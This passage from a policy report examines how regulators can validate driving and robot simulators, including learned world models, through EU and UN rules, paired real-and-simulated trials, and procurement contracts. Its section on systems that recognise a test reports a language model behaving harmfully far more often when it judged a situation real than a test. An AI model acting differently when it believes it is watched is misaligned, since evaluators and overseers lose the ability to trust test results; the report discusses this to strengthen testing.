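| 0.05 seconds | 40.7 m |
| 0.01 seconds | 40.4 m |
| Exact formula | 40.3 m |

The difference is called discretisation error. It shrinks in proportion to the time step, and a mistake in the code would usually change that pattern. The regulation requires the manufacturer to document estimates of numerical errors, and gives discretisation and rounding as examples. It also mentions comparison with exact solutions, but only "if applicable".

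Sensitivity analysis shows which inputs matter most. According to the formula, 1 per cent more friction shortens the stopping distance by about 1 per cent, while 1 per cent more speed lengthens it by about 2 per cent. The manufacturer has to identify the most critical parameters this way and take particular care when fitting them to data.

Validation compares the simulator with the real world. The manufacturer chooses what to measure, such as speed over time or the moment when braking starts, and selects test scenarios that cover as much of the operational design domain as possible. Under the regulation, it can validate the tyre, camera and traffic models separately, test combinations of them, test the complete system, or use several of these methods together. Ciuffo and colleagues add that the scenarios used for validation should differ from those used to fit the simulator's parameters,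 because otherwise the tests would not show whether the simulator is accurate in other scenarios.

The manufacturer also has to work out how uncertain the results are and leave a suitable safety margin. Suppose it measures the wet road's friction coefficient as between 0.36 and 0.44. A stop from 64 km/h could then take 37 to 45 metres. To stop within 40 metres at the lowest friction in that range, the shuttle would have to slow down to about 60 km/h. The manufacturer should separate natural variation, such as the difference between one wet road and another, from uncertainty that more measurements would reduce.

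All this goes into a "simulation handbook", which the manufacturer keeps up to date for as long as it uses the simulator. The authority assesses the documents and "may" run physical tests of the complete tool. It isn't required to run them, so it could approve the toolchain on the documents alone.

### How a bad simulator could score well

The freedom to choose measures can hide a serious error. The guide lists Pearson correlation as a way to compare a simulated signal with a real one, and advises that values close to 1 suggest good agreement. The skidding car's world model treats a friction coefficient of 0.4 as 0.6. When the car brakes from 78 km/h, its speed falls in a straight line both in the model and on the road, so the correlation is exactly 1 even though the two speeds fall at different rates.

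| Measure, up to the moment the simulated car stops | Result |
|---|---|
| Pearson correlation of the speeds | 1.00 |
| Root mean square error in speed | 15 km/h |
| Largest error in speed | 26 km/h |

The real car is still travelling at 26 km/h when the simulated one has stopped, and it needs 60 metres to stop instead of 40. The guide's formula for relative error exposes the problem:

relative error = |real − simulated| / real × 100 = |60 − 40| / 60 × 100 = 33 per cent

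The guide also takes the absolute value of the correlation, so a simulated car that steadily accelerated when the controller braked would score 1 as well. Few engineers would miss that fault, and the guide also offers better measures, but an authority should ask for errors in metres or kilometres per hour before it looks at any correlation.

### Replacing the toolchain with one learned network

Suppose the manufacturer replaces its whole toolchain with one learned network. The network takes the latest camera images and the controller's commands, and generates the next images. It contains no separate tyre model and no friction parameter.

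The manufacturer can still meet several duties. It can state that it will use the network only for wet urban roads at up to 50 km/h, and the authority can hold it to that. The manufacturer can also keep each version of the network and label every result with the version that produced it. If it bought the network from a start-up, it has to explain why it trusts the start-up's work. It can also compare simulated and real stopping distances, although engineers must first estimate the simulated distance from the generated images, which adds error.

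The guide's method for testing a complete toolchain suits a learned network particularly well, because it doesn't require access to the toolchain's individual parts. Engineers first replay a real drive in the simulator and compare the generated sensor data with the recorded data. Next, they run the vehicle's perception software on both sets of data and compare what it detects. Finally, they let the automated driving system control the simulated vehicle and compare the outcome with a real test. The last comparison matters most for a learned simulator, because replays are missing the same kinds of actions as the training data.

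The procedure works less well where it assumes that engineers can look inside the simulator. The underlying difficulty is that Part 4 requires enough validation scenarios to support the claim that the toolchain "will perform in the same manner" outside the validated scope. Engineers can defend that claim for a tyre model that uses known physics, since the same laws hold at 50 and at 60 km/h. They usually have no comparable justification for a learned network, because its behaviour in new conditions depends on what it happened to learn.

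#### Equations and exact solutions

A learned video model may generate 24 images a second, but the interval between images isn't a time step in the sense of the table above. Shortening it doesn't bring the images closer to an exact solution, because the model has no equation to solve. Measuring the network's rounding errors shows only how accurately the computer carries out the network's arithmetic. Even if the arithmetic were perfect, the simulated road could still have more grip than a real one.

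Manufacturers can still comply with the regulation, because it requires comparison with exact solutions only where that makes sense and gives discretisation error only as an example of a numerical error. But a manufacturer could comply by discussing only rounding errors, and the authority would learn nothing about how the simulated car brakes.

Testing the network against known physical relationships would be a useful substitute. At constant friction, doubling the speed should quadruple the braking distance, and changing the colour of the car ahead should not affect it. Engineers can run thousands of such checks without visiting a track, and could do so under the existing duty to search for inputs that produce unrealistic behaviour. However, the checks can't show that the friction is right, because a network that consistently behaves as if friction were 0.6 also quadruples the distance when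 the speed doubles.

Sensitivity analysis needs a similar change, because altering one of a network's billions of weights by 1 per cent would usually reveal very little. Engineers can instead vary the inputs, such as the starting speed or the amount of rain in the first image, and see how much the result changes.

#### Testing the parts

The regulation allows a manufacturer to validate only the complete system, so a learned network can comply. But Ciuffo and colleagues want both the parts and the whole tested for maximum credibility, because manufacturers will use the simulator in conditions that nobody has tested. Testing parts separately also saves work. If tyres, cameras and traffic each need testing in ten conditions, that takes 30 tests, plus some of the complete system. In a single network the three may affect each other in ways nobody designed, so testers may have to consider all 1,000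 combinations of conditions.

The lowest of the guide's four grades for modelling methods is for fully empirical models, which fit data without reconstructing the physics behind them. A purely learned simulator belongs in that grade. This is a little unfair within the simulator's tested range, where a learned camera model may well produce more realistic images than an engineered one. The grade reflects how a model was built, and measured errors are better evidence where they exist. Outside the tested range there are no measured errors, so the low grade is justified.

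Manufacturers can avoid part of this problem by combining methods. A physics engine could calculate the shuttle's movement while a learned network generates its camera images. Engineers could then check the friction setting against a real road and test the images separately. They could also drive a real vehicle on a track and feed it simulated traffic, which the guide calls vehicle-in-the-loop testing. The brakes and the wet surface are then real, so the test doesn't rely on a simulated friction value. According to the guide, however, such tests usually bypass the vehicle's own sensors and give its software a list of nearby objects instead.

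#### Data from the web

The binding rules on data pedigree mainly cover the data a manufacturer uses to validate its simulator and fit its parameters. The guide also recommends storing and tracing the data used to develop the simulator. For the best score, the manufacturer must know all the input data, trace them to the real system and give their accuracy, precision and uncertainty.

A network trained on web video will rarely reach that score. A clip of a car braking in the rain seldom comes with the car's speed, the state of its tyres or the friction of the road. The manufacturer could still comply with the regulation by documenting a small, careful set of track tests and saying little about the millions of clips used to train the network. For some purposes that would be reasonable, because good predictions on new tests are stronger evidence than well-documented training data. But the manufacturer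 has to show that the tests are new. If it doesn't know what was in the training data, it can't rule out that the network was trained on footage of the same track.

#### Running a random simulation again

Many world models produce a different result each time they run. Part 4 allows random models, provided the manufacturer measures how much the results vary and can repeat a test with exactly the same result. The variation is easy to measure, but it shows only how much the model's results differ from each other. A hundred simulated stops of between 39 and 41 metres would look reassuring even if the real car needed 60 metres to stop.

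Repeating a simulation exactly is harder. The engineers can save the random seed, the number from which a computer generates its random choices. But graphics processors may add numbers in a different order on each run, which changes the rounding. Such differences can grow when the network's outputs become its next inputs. If each step enlarged a difference by a fifth, a millionth of a millimetre would grow to more than a millimetre after 76 steps, or just over three seconds at 24 images a second.

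Software settings can often prevent this, though they usually make the model run more slowly. The manufacturer would also have to keep the weights, the software and suitable hardware. A company that rents a model over the internet may not be able to keep any of these, so an authority should not accept evidence from a hosted model unless the supplier keeps the exact version available for inspection.

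#### Results from before retraining

Part 4 lets manufacturers carry over results from previous credibility assessments. This is sensible for a conventional toolchain, because if engineers replace the tyre model, their old tests of the camera model are still valid. But retraining a neural network can change any of its weights, so an update meant to improve how it simulates pedestrians could also change how simulated cars brake.

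For release history, the guide gives a new or heavily changed model a score of 1 out of 4 and a nearly unchanged one a 4. The right score for a retrained network is unclear, because its structure may be identical even though every weight has changed. A cautious authority would treat it as a new model until tests showed otherwise.

The manufacturer would not have to repeat its track tests to check a retrained simulator. Retraining doesn't change the real shuttle's stopping distances, so engineers can compare the new version with the old measurements for little more than the cost of computing. The authority should keep some of those measurements secret, or developers may train the simulator to reproduce them.

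### The new United Nations rules

The UN's forum for vehicle regulations adopted two sets of rules on automated driving at its session of 22–26 June 2026 (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026). One of them, UN Regulation No. 185, belongs to a 1958 agreement under which countries recognise each other's vehicle approvals. It is not yet in force. A notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives countries six months to object, and the regulation fails only if more than a fifth of them do.

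The matching Global Technical Regulation No. 26 comes under a separate 1998 agreement whose members include the United States. *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), from the US road safety agency NHTSA, explains that each member then starts its own process for writing all or part of the text into national law, and notifies the forum if it can't. NHTSA is also updating its voluntary guidance on automated driving.

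Both UN texts make simulation one part of the evidence. According to *ADS* (2026), the UN Economic Commission for Europe's summary of the global regulation, manufacturers must combine virtual, track and real-world testing. They must also present a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a briefing on the draft by the law firm Sidley, contrasts this approach with a single performance measure that every vehicle must meet.

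UN News (2026) reports that virtual testing tools must meet "strict credibility criteria". "Strict" probably refers more to how thorough the assessment is than to numerical limits. According to the session reports in UNECE's *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), a Japanese official who co-chaired the drafting group explained that both texts rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring in service than on tests with fixed pass marks.

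A safety case could help an assessor identify a weak learned simulator. Suppose a manufacturer claims that its shuttle stops in time on wet roads because it did so in 10,000 simulated stops. That argument depends on the simulator predicting wet stops correctly. If the manufacturer's only evidence for this is that the simulator produces realistic images, the assessor can reject the whole argument. But the assessor has to know from another source that realistic images are poor evidence of correct physics.

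UNECE's *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations* (2026) covers frameworks for judging the credibility of simulations and explains the regulations' requirements with examples. GlobalAutoRegs notes that it introduces no new obligations. UNECE's vehicle regulations forum may adopt it in March 2027, according to UNECE's *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document* (2026). UNECE's published summaries of the regulations and the guidance discuss simulation without distinguishing learned simulators from engineered ones.

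Authorities can run confirmatory tests to check a manufacturer's claims. The European Commission's *ADS* (2026), a proposal from April, would also allow these tests to be virtual, as long as they are within the scope and capability of the toolchain. Virtual tests make sense when the simulator's accuracy is well established, and they let an authority try many more scenarios. But if an authority checks a claim about wet roads in the manufacturer's own simulator, its test will repeat any error in how the simulator models skidding, and a car that skids on real roads could pass both the manufacturer's test and the authority's.

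The drafters could address learned simulators in the next phase of their work. GlobalAutoRegs lists a first meeting in The Hague from 7 December 2026 and a deadline of January 2029 for draft proposals. The topics include end-to-end driving systems, in which one AI model does everything from perception to decisions. Japan has raised concerns about how hard it is to understand such systems, reproduce their behaviour and find the cause of an accident. The same concerns apply to a simulator that consists of one AI model, but the summary of topics has no separate item for learned simulators. A UN group on AI in vehicles also plans to submit a reference document in June 2027, according to a GlobalAutoRegs summary.

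### Medical devices and military systems

The US Food and Drug Administration has a comparable procedure for medical devices. Under its 2023 guidance on the credibility of computational models, a company first specifies the question to be answered and the model's role in answering it. The company then judges the risk of relying on the model, which depends on how much the model influences the decision and how much harm a wrong decision could do. Higher risk calls for stronger evidence. The company sets its goals for that evidence before collecting it, which makes it harder to lower the standard after a disappointing result.

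However, the guidance covers models based on physics or biological mechanisms, and excludes stand-alone machine learning. A company could use it for a simulation of blood flowing through a heart valve, but not for a learned video generator such as SurgWorld. The method could still be adapted. In January 2025 the agency published draft guidance that applied much the same reasoning to AI models used to produce evidence about drugs.

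Tran criticised the Pentagon's Manual 5000.101, on testing AI-enabled and autonomous systems, for not checking training environments. A companion, Manual 5000.102, covers the validation of simulations used in operational tests, but not of those a contractor used only for training. A drone could therefore learn faulty behaviour in a flawed training environment, and testers would find it only if their own tests happened to trigger it.

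European vehicle law has a similar gap. Part 4 covers simulators that manufacturers use to validate a driving system, and the guide confirms that its rules on managing simulator versions do not apply to simulators used in development. If a manufacturer trains a shuttle's driving system in one simulator and tests it in another, the authority assesses only the second. That is acceptable when the second is reliable and independent of the first. If the manufacturer uses the same simulator for both, the exploitability gap may be large, but Part 4 does not expressly require the manufacturer to disclose that it did so.

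### What regulators would have to change

The Commission could adapt the EU procedure to learned environments without writing a new law for world models. Some changes need only new guidance, because the regulation already allows the methods. Others would require amending the regulation, because they would add obligations, which guidance can't do.

| Subject | Change for a learned simulator | Means |
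|---|---|---|
| Training | Disclose whether the controller trained in the simulator or on the same recordings, and include that controller in the validation | Amendment |
| Verification | Test simulated behaviour against known physical relationships | Guidance |
| Validation measures | Report errors in physical units, with correlations only as a supplement | Guidance |
| Scope | Accept results only for tested conditions, unless the manufacturer can justify going beyond them | Amendment |
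| Training data | Show that the validation tests were not in the training data | Amendment |
| Repetition | Keep the weights, random seeds and software, and let the authority run any test again | Guidance |
| Retraining | Repeat all comparisons with real measurements before relying on earlier results | Amendment |

The limit on scope would restrict manufacturers most, because they want simulation for situations that are too rare or dangerous to test, and a strict limit would rule out many of them. The exception for justified extrapolation is therefore important. A manufacturer might show, for example, that a physics engine controls the vehicle's movement and that the learned part only draws the scene. It might also train several networks on different recordings and show that they agree. Part 4 already suggests comparing different modelling approaches to estimate uncertainty. Agreement between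 networks is weaker evidence than the use of a physics engine, because all the networks may have learned from drivers who slow down in the rain.

The rule on retraining may also meet resistance. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the Netherlands proposed in October 2026 that UN vehicle rules regulate AI through a company's management processes, without product-specific AI tests or a new approval for each model update. Manufacturers update software often, and requiring a full approval each time would discourage them from fixing faults. Repeating the comparisons with stored measurements would be a reasonable compromise. A manufacturer could do this automatically for every update and would need to involve the authority only if the results changed by more than an agreed amount.

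The wording should not depend on the term "world model", because the UN group's mandate requires its proposals to be technology-neutral. A rule about simulators "whose components cannot be validated separately" would meet that condition, and would cover a learned network without including every toolchain that has a little machine learning in it. The Commission could make the EU changes much sooner than the UN group's 2029 deadline, because it can use an implementing act, as it did to amend the regulation in March. Such an act needs a technical committee's support but no vote in the European Parliament. The Commission would have to coordinate its changes with the UN group's proposals, however. The UN regulation on driver-assistance systems also has its own principles for assessing virtual toolchains, and a manufacturer should not have to prepare a different handbook for each set of rules.

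## How much real-world testing to require, and who should run it

A regulator who accepts simulation as part of the evidence must still decide how many real tests to require alongside it. Zhang and colleagues want public policy to define that amount before deployment, however well a system scores in simulation, but they don't suggest a figure. The right number depends on how precise the answer has to be and on how well the simulator predicts the results of individual real tests.

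### Why more simulated runs don't remove a bias

Suppose a robot picks up a part successfully 85 per cent of the time in reality and 95 per cent of the time in simulation. For a success rate p measured over N runs, the usual margin of error at 95 per cent confidence is

margin = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/N)

The margin of error accounts for chance variation between simulated runs, but not for differences between the simulator and the world. It falls from 4.3 percentage points after 100 simulated runs to 0.4 after 10,000. The manufacturer can then report a success rate of 95 per cent, give or take 0.4, even if the true rate is 85 per cent.

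The bias in simulated results varies, as it did between weak and strong controllers in the *DreamTrue* experiments, so an inspector can't correct for it by subtracting a fixed number of points from every result. *GigaWorld-1* (2026), a study of world models as robot evaluators, found that they overestimated success in some cases and underestimated it in others, depending on the model and the task. In *Persistent Robot World Models* (2026), both world models tested made tasks easier than they were in reality, although five real attempts per controller and task are too few to measure the error well. Any correction therefore has to be based on real trials of the same machine on the same kind of task.

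### Correcting a simulator with paired trials

Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, describe a method for making this correction, which they call SureSim. The evaluator draws up a long list of test situations, simulates all of them, then picks a few at random and runs those in reality too. These paired trials show how far the simulator is out on average:

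estimated success rate = average of (real result − simulated result) in the paired trials + average simulated result in all runs

With n paired trials and N further simulations, and with Yᵢ for the real result in situation i and fᵢ for the simulated one, this is

μ̂ = (1/n) Σᵢ₌₁ⁿ (Yᵢ − fᵢ) + (1/(n + N)) Σᵢ₌₁ⁿ⁺ᴺ fᵢ

Suppose the robot succeeds in 83 of 100 real trials and in 94 of the matching simulations, and its success rate over all the simulated runs is 95 per cent. The estimate is (83 − 94) + 95 = 84 per cent. The first term, called the "rectifier", corrects the simulator's bias. The estimate is higher than the 83 per cent from the real trials alone because those 100 situations were slightly harder than average in simulation.

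Badithela and colleagues tried the method on a robot arm with about 120 objects, mostly toy kitchen items. Software built a three-dimensional model of each object from a single image, and a conventional physics simulator reproduced the robot, its cameras and the table. The team tested two controllers. The first had been trained only to put a tomato on a plate, and the team tested it on the other objects. The second, a general-purpose model called π0, had been trained to put seven kinds of object in a box. The team scored each attempt from 0 to 1, with half a point for a successful grasp. The estimates used 60 paired trials, plus up to 700 further simulations for the first controller and more than 2,100 for the second.

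| Controller | Correlation between simulated and real results | Real trials saved |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on the tomato | 0.72 | Over 25% |
| π0, four starting positions | 0.59 | Over 20% |
| π0, three starting positions | −0.05 | None |

The last two rows differ only in whether they include a fourth starting position, which was difficult both in reality and in simulation. Without that position, the simulator could no longer predict which attempts would go better. So much of a simulator's apparent skill may come from one obvious difference between easy and hard situations.

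SureSim gained little from simulation beyond 5,000 runs, even when the team reused objects to reach 50,000. The rectifier, which corrects for the difference between simulated and real results, comes from just 60 real trials. Its uncertainty limits how precise the final estimate can be, however many simulations are run.

A regulator should be cautious about applying the result to world models, because the simulator was a conventional physics engine. The method also assumes that the extra simulated situations resemble the paired ones, but the extra objects came from online collections, since no large set of real objects with matching digital models exists. If the online objects were easier to grip than the paired ones, the estimate would be too high. An authority can avoid this problem by fixing the full list of situations first and choosing the real trials from it at random.

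### How many real trials are enough

Suppose an authority expects a success rate of about 90 per cent and wants to know it to within 5 points, at 95 per cent confidence. Without simulation it needs

n = 1.96² × 0.9 × 0.1 / 0.05² = 138.3

which rounds up to 139 real trials. Simulation can reduce this number if the evaluator gives the simulated results the right weight. SureSim always gives them full weight. Later versions of the technique, which statisticians call prediction-powered inference, reduce the weight when the simulator predicts reality poorly. With the best weight and unlimited simulation, the number of real trials is multiplied by 1 − ρ², where ρ is the correlation between the simulated and real results of the same trial. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) gives the same rule.

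| Correlation ρ | Calculation | Real trials needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 138.3 × 1 | 139 |
| 0.5 | 138.3 × 0.75 | 104 |
| 0.8 | 138.3 × 0.36 | 50 |

"Unlimited" is less demanding than it sounds. *Using AI Predictions to Augment Rather Than Replace Surveys* (2026) gives the variance of the estimate, as a multiple of the variance of a single trial, as

ρ²/N + (1 − ρ²)/n

If the correlation is 0.8 and there are 50 real trials and 10,000 simulated ones, the first term is 0.00006 and the second is 0.0072. A million more simulated trials would narrow the margin of error by less than half of one per cent.

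The correlation in this formula measures how well the simulator predicts the results of individual attempts. A figure of 0.98 in a robotics paper usually compares the average scores of several controllers instead. A simulator can get every average right and still be unable to predict which attempts will fail, and then it saves no real trials.

Bias also limits the correlation. The robot at the start of this section fails 15 per cent of the time in reality and 5 per cent of the time in simulation. Even if every simulated failure also happens in reality, two-thirds of the real failures have no simulated counterpart, so the correlation can't exceed 0.55 and the saving can't exceed 30 per cent. Evaluators can do better by simulating each situation many times with small variations, as Badithela and colleagues did. A success rate of only 70 per cent across those runs would reveal a risk that a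 single successful run would hide.

The numbers in the table are reliable only if the trials are independent, the situations are a random sample of those the machine will face, and neither the machine nor the simulator changes during the test. The sample must also be large enough for the usual bell-curve approximation, which is doubtful with 50 trials and about five failures. SureSim avoids that approximation, so it is less efficient. At a correlation of 0.72, the formula gives a saving of 52 per cent, about twice what the experiment achieved. The fixed weight and limited number of simulations account for part of the difference.

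*Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) warns that with few real trials, poor predictions can make an estimate worse. The evaluator has to estimate the best weight for the predictions from the same small sample, which adds error, and *No Free Lunch* (2025) works out when the gain outweighs that error. An authority could begin with a pilot of 60 paired trials to get a rough estimate of the correlation. If the pilot found a correlation of 0.59, the true value could plausibly lie between 0.4 and 0.73, and the saving in real trials between 16 and 54 per cent. It would be prudent to plan for the lower figure.

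Some studies report much larger savings. *Sim2Val* (2025) found that 138 paired driving episodes at intersections, plus 781 further simulations, gave as precise a result as 807 real episodes would have. But the correlation was 0.995, and the study measured the closest distance to another vehicle, which every episode provides. A yes-or-no result such as a collision is much harder to predict. Badithela and colleagues also tested a related method of combining real and simulated data, and found that its stated margins could become less reliable as they added simulated runs.

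*Beyond Binary Success* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applied prediction-powered inference to a robot that grasps objects by particular parts. One controller had a success rate of 65 per cent in a larger real test, but estimates from sets of 20 real trials ranged from 55 to 75 per cent. Correcting these estimates with simulation reduced their standard deviation from 11.5 percentage points to 2.6. That is a far larger reduction than the formula allows, because simulation and reality disagreed in 19 of the 60 paired trials. This corresponds to a correlation of only about 0.3, which could reduce the number of real trials needed by about 10 per cent. The comparison used just three sets of trials, so most of the improvement was probably luck.

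### Rare harms

A success rate near 90 per cent helps show whether a robot does its job. But regulators usually worry more about harms that happen once in many thousands of attempts, and paired trials are much less helpful for assessing those.

Suppose a machine completes n real trials without failure. The highest failure rate p still plausible at 95 per cent confidence satisfies (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n for large n.

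| Real trials without a failure | Highest plausible failure rate |
|---|---|
| 100 | 3% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 100,000 | 0.003% |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001%, or one in a million |

A system that completes 1,000 trials without a failure could still have a failure rate of 0.3 per cent. At that rate, a shuttle that makes 200 trips a day would fail about four times a week.

Adding simulated runs doesn't lower this limit. A million extra runs can show that simulated failures are very rare, but they can't detect real failures that the simulator misses. Only the paired trials can do that, and after 1,000 of them without a failure, the rate of missed failures could still be as high as 0.3 per cent. Claiming a lower rate would require another assumption, such as that the simulator's physics is correct in the conditions that matter.

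A large set of trials can also include too few in a particular condition. If one trip in a hundred takes place on a wet night, 1,000 random trials include about ten of them. Even if all ten succeed, the failure rate on wet nights could still be 26 per cent.

An authority can estimate the risk of a rare harm by multiplying how often a dangerous situation arises by how often the system fails in it. Suppose records show that a child runs out in front of a shuttle on one trip in 10,000. Testers stage the situation 300 times with a dummy, and the shuttle avoids it every time. The shuttle then probably fails less than 1 per cent of the time in that situation, so the risk of it hitting a child this way is below one in a million trips. This takes 300 staged tests instead of three million ordinary trips. The calculation works only if the records are complete and the dummy behaves enough like a child,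 and it covers no other danger.

Testers should also record how close each run came to failure. A shuttle that stops 20 centimetres from the dummy in all 300 runs gets the same perfect score as one that stops five metres away, but a slightly wetter road could make the first shuttle hit the dummy. Simulation helps testers choose which situations to stage, as it did when Google DeepMind's team searched its video simulator for dangerous behaviour.

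### Systems that recognise a test

A system may also behave differently in a test than in real use. In an Anthropic experiment that Tran describes, a language model behaved harmfully in 55 per cent of the runs in which it concluded that the situation was real, and in 7 per cent of those in which it concluded that the situation was a test. The model acted only through text, and the comparison doesn't prove that its conclusion caused the difference. Tran worries that a machine with a better internal model of reality may also be better at detecting that its surroundings are simulated.

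Even a simple system can behave differently when it is being tested. Volkswagen programmed diesel cars to detect emissions tests and reduce pollution only while one was under way. A controller could also behave differently in simulation without anyone intending it, by reacting to some visual quirk of the generated video.

Paired trials offer partial protection. If a robot is more careful in simulation than on a test track, the difference shows up in the rectifier. But the robot may also recognise a test track by its dummies and painted lines, and be more careful there too. Both the simulated and the real result would then be too favourable. Evaluators should therefore run some of the real trials in ordinary surroundings, with a human ready to intervene and nothing to mark them as tests. They can then check whether the robot behaves the same way on the track and in the street under similar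 conditions.

### Who runs the tests, and who chooses them

The statistics depend on choosing real trials at random from a representative list of scenarios. Manufacturers have a reason to prefer an easier list, and even honest ones may choose one, because engineers tend to test the conditions they designed the machine for. Zhang and colleagues therefore want both the people who run an evaluation and the people who define its conditions to be independent. An outside laboratory that ran the manufacturer's list of scenarios would meet only the first requirement.

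Abdu and Jacobs point out in *AI Evaluation and the Standards Metaphor* that the companies that create AI are also key players in designing and marketing the evaluations of it. Simulation strengthens their position because the most useful simulator of a machine is often the vendor's own. Zhang and colleagues argue that unless a public agency has access to that simulator or to an independently validated alternative, the agency depends on the vendor both to build the system and to validate it.

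The buyer may not be a neutral judge either. *The Law of Evaluation* (Ho, Martin and Tagal, 2026) describes how the US Department of Homeland Security reported on software that selects travellers and cargo for inspection. The software was "over target" on every measure, including uptime and the value of drugs seized, but none covered accuracy or false alarms. A mayor who has already announced a launch date for driverless shuttles has a similar reason to choose easy targets. Evaluators should therefore be free to publish unwelcome results, and the public should be able to see the list of tests.

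Zhang and colleagues want sector agencies to define the relevant operating conditions and reporting requirements while NIST develops the evaluation methods. For paired trials, NIST might specify how to select the trials and calculate the margin of error, and the road safety agency might specify speeds, weather and types of obstacle. This division makes sense because the same method for comparing simulated and real results can be used for both drones and delivery robots, but the conditions that matter are different for each.

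NIST's ability to do its part is less certain. In June 2025 the US government renamed NIST's AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and shifted its focus towards competitiveness and national security. NIST had also begun a programme to assess AI in realistic use. Its pilot covered seven applications and involved 51 people trying to provoke faults and 19 ordinary testers. The scenarios concerned television spoilers, meal plans and travel plans, which are very different from physical tests such as measuring braking distances. Ho and colleagues found no public evidence that the programme was continuing.

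### What a buyer can put in the contract

A public buyer can refuse to pay, a power that a regulator may lack. But a careless contract can take away the buyer's right to test. Ho and colleagues describe a leading law school that nearly bought an AI product under a licence that prohibited any "test or review" of it. The vendor dropped the clause after last-minute negotiations, which suggests that it may have been standard wording that other customers had accepted.

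US federal buyers are in a better position to require testing. The Federal Acquisition Regulation lets an agency test a first example of a new product before committing to a full purchase. It also requires contractors to keep evidence that their goods meet the contract's quality requirements, and standard terms for commercial products reserve the government's right to inspect or test them. Under April 2025 guidance from the White House budget office, AI contracts must also support regular independent evaluation and must not stop an agency from disclosing test results internally.

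The word "internally" leaves a gap, because an agency may need to share the results with an outside laboratory. Ho and colleagues want the budget office to make clear that agencies may do so, with suitable safeguards. They also want clauses that prohibit testing to be unenforceable in high-stakes contracts. The existing guidance is easier to change than a statute, because a new administration can withdraw it.

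None of these rules binds a city that buys a shuttle with its own money, but the city can copy them. For a product that relies on a learned environment, the contract should at least:

- let an evaluator chosen and paid by the city run its own scenarios in the vendor's simulator
- make acceptance and payment depend on real tests as well as simulated ones
- require the vendor to keep the tested versions of the simulator and the driving system, and to repeat the comparison after significant updates
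- allow the city to share results with its evaluator, safety authorities and other public buyers.

Having the city choose and pay the evaluator matters because an evaluator whose next contract depends on the vendor is not independent of it. Ho and colleagues cite an experiment with auditors of polluting firms in India as evidence that independent auditors report more truthfully.

### A city buys a driverless shuttle

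Suppose a vendor tells a city that its shuttle handles 98 per cent of difficult traffic situations without help, based on 50,000 simulated runs. *Validating Claims About AI* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) recommends that policymakers ask what is being claimed, what was tested and whether the two match. The vendor's claim is about the city's streets, but it tested the shuttle in its own simulator, with wet roads in 5 per cent of the situations. Wet roads make up 40 per cent of the city's driving conditions, so the test doesn't match the claim.

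The city hires a university laboratory, which draws up 3,000 situations from bus drivers' reports, weather records and a survey of the route. The vendor simulates all 3,000. The laboratory selects 150 at random, 90 on dry roads and 60 on wet ones, and stages them with a real shuttle and a safety driver. A trial counts as a failure if the safety driver has to step in. (All the figures are invented.)

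| | Dry roads | Wet roads | All paired trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trials | 90 | 60 | 150 |
| Real successes | 87 | 51 | 138 (92%) |
| Simulated successes | 88 | 59 | 147 (98%) |

The shuttle succeeds in 97 per cent of the 3,000 simulated situations, so the corrected estimate is (92 − 98) + 97 = 91 per cent. If all three simulated failures also occurred in reality, the margin of error is about 3.9 points, only slightly smaller than the 4.3 points for the real trials alone. Both estimates rule out the vendor's figure of 98 per cent.

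The choice of conditions explains part of the difference. If the real trials had used the vendor's mix, with 5 per cent on wet roads, the shuttle would have succeeded in about 96 per cent of them instead of 92. An independent laboratory that used the vendor's list would have reported that higher figure in good faith. The rest of the difference comes from the simulator, which missed nine real failures, eight of them on wet roads. The laboratory can now measure the shuttle's braking distance on a wet street and compare it with the simulated distance.

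If the contract requires a success rate of 95 per cent, the city should reject the shuttle for wet weather. It can't yet accept the shuttle for dry weather either, because 87 successes in 90 trials are also compatible with a true rate of about 91 per cent. It could pay for more dry trials, or begin a dry-weather service with safety drivers on board and count their interventions. If the vendor corrects the simulator and retrains the shuttle, the laboratory should draw new situations for the next test, since the vendor has seen the old ones.

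The city can still learn little about serious injuries from the 150 trials. Before approving passenger service without a safety driver, it would also need the staged tests of rare dangers and the vehicle authority's approval of the shuttle itself.

### Cost, secrecy and expertise

Vendors and buyers will object that real tests are expensive. Suppose a real trial costs $500 and a simulated one $1. The 139 real trials from the earlier example cost $69,500. If the correlation between simulated and real results is 0.8, 50 real trials and 10,000 simulated ones cost $35,000. If it is 0.5, the combined test costs $62,000, and reproducing each real scene in the simulator could easily use up the $7,500 saved. A city with a mediocre simulator may be better off spending its money on more real trials.

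Cities can also share the cost. A given shuttle brakes over the same distance on the same surface in any city, so only tests that depend on local streets need repeating. Zhang and colleagues want governments to fund this work as research rather than expect vendors or agencies to produce it on demand. In 2017 a US federal commission similarly proposed letting agencies set aside a small part of their programme budgets for evaluation, but Congress left the proposal out of the resulting law. One per cent of a $10 million shuttle contract would pay for any of the tests above.

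Some companies object that testing slows innovation. Ho and colleagues reply that testing makes vendors compete on demonstrated performance instead of marketing, and could help useful products spread faster. This is plausible when buyers can't otherwise tell a good shuttle from a bad one, but Ho and colleagues offer it as a possibility and have no measurements to support it.

Trade secrets are a more serious objection, because a simulator can reveal how a vehicle's sensors work and when they fail. But paired trials require only the simulated results, not the simulator's code or weights. The vendor can run the city's situations on its own computers and submit the results before the real trials begin, so it can't adjust them afterwards.

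The evaluator has to keep the test situations secret from the vendor. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that current arrangements for outside testing protect evaluators particularly poorly, and explores cryptographic and hardware-based solutions. For a shuttle, a simpler precaution helps a great deal. The vendor first fixes the versions of its simulator and driving system and gives the city a digital fingerprint of the files, a short code that changes if anyone alters them. The evaluator reveals the situations only after that.

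The city can learn from test results alone that a simulator is wrong about wet roads, but it may need access to the simulator's data or internal workings to find out why. If the vendor refuses that access even under a confidentiality agreement, the city should count only the real trials.

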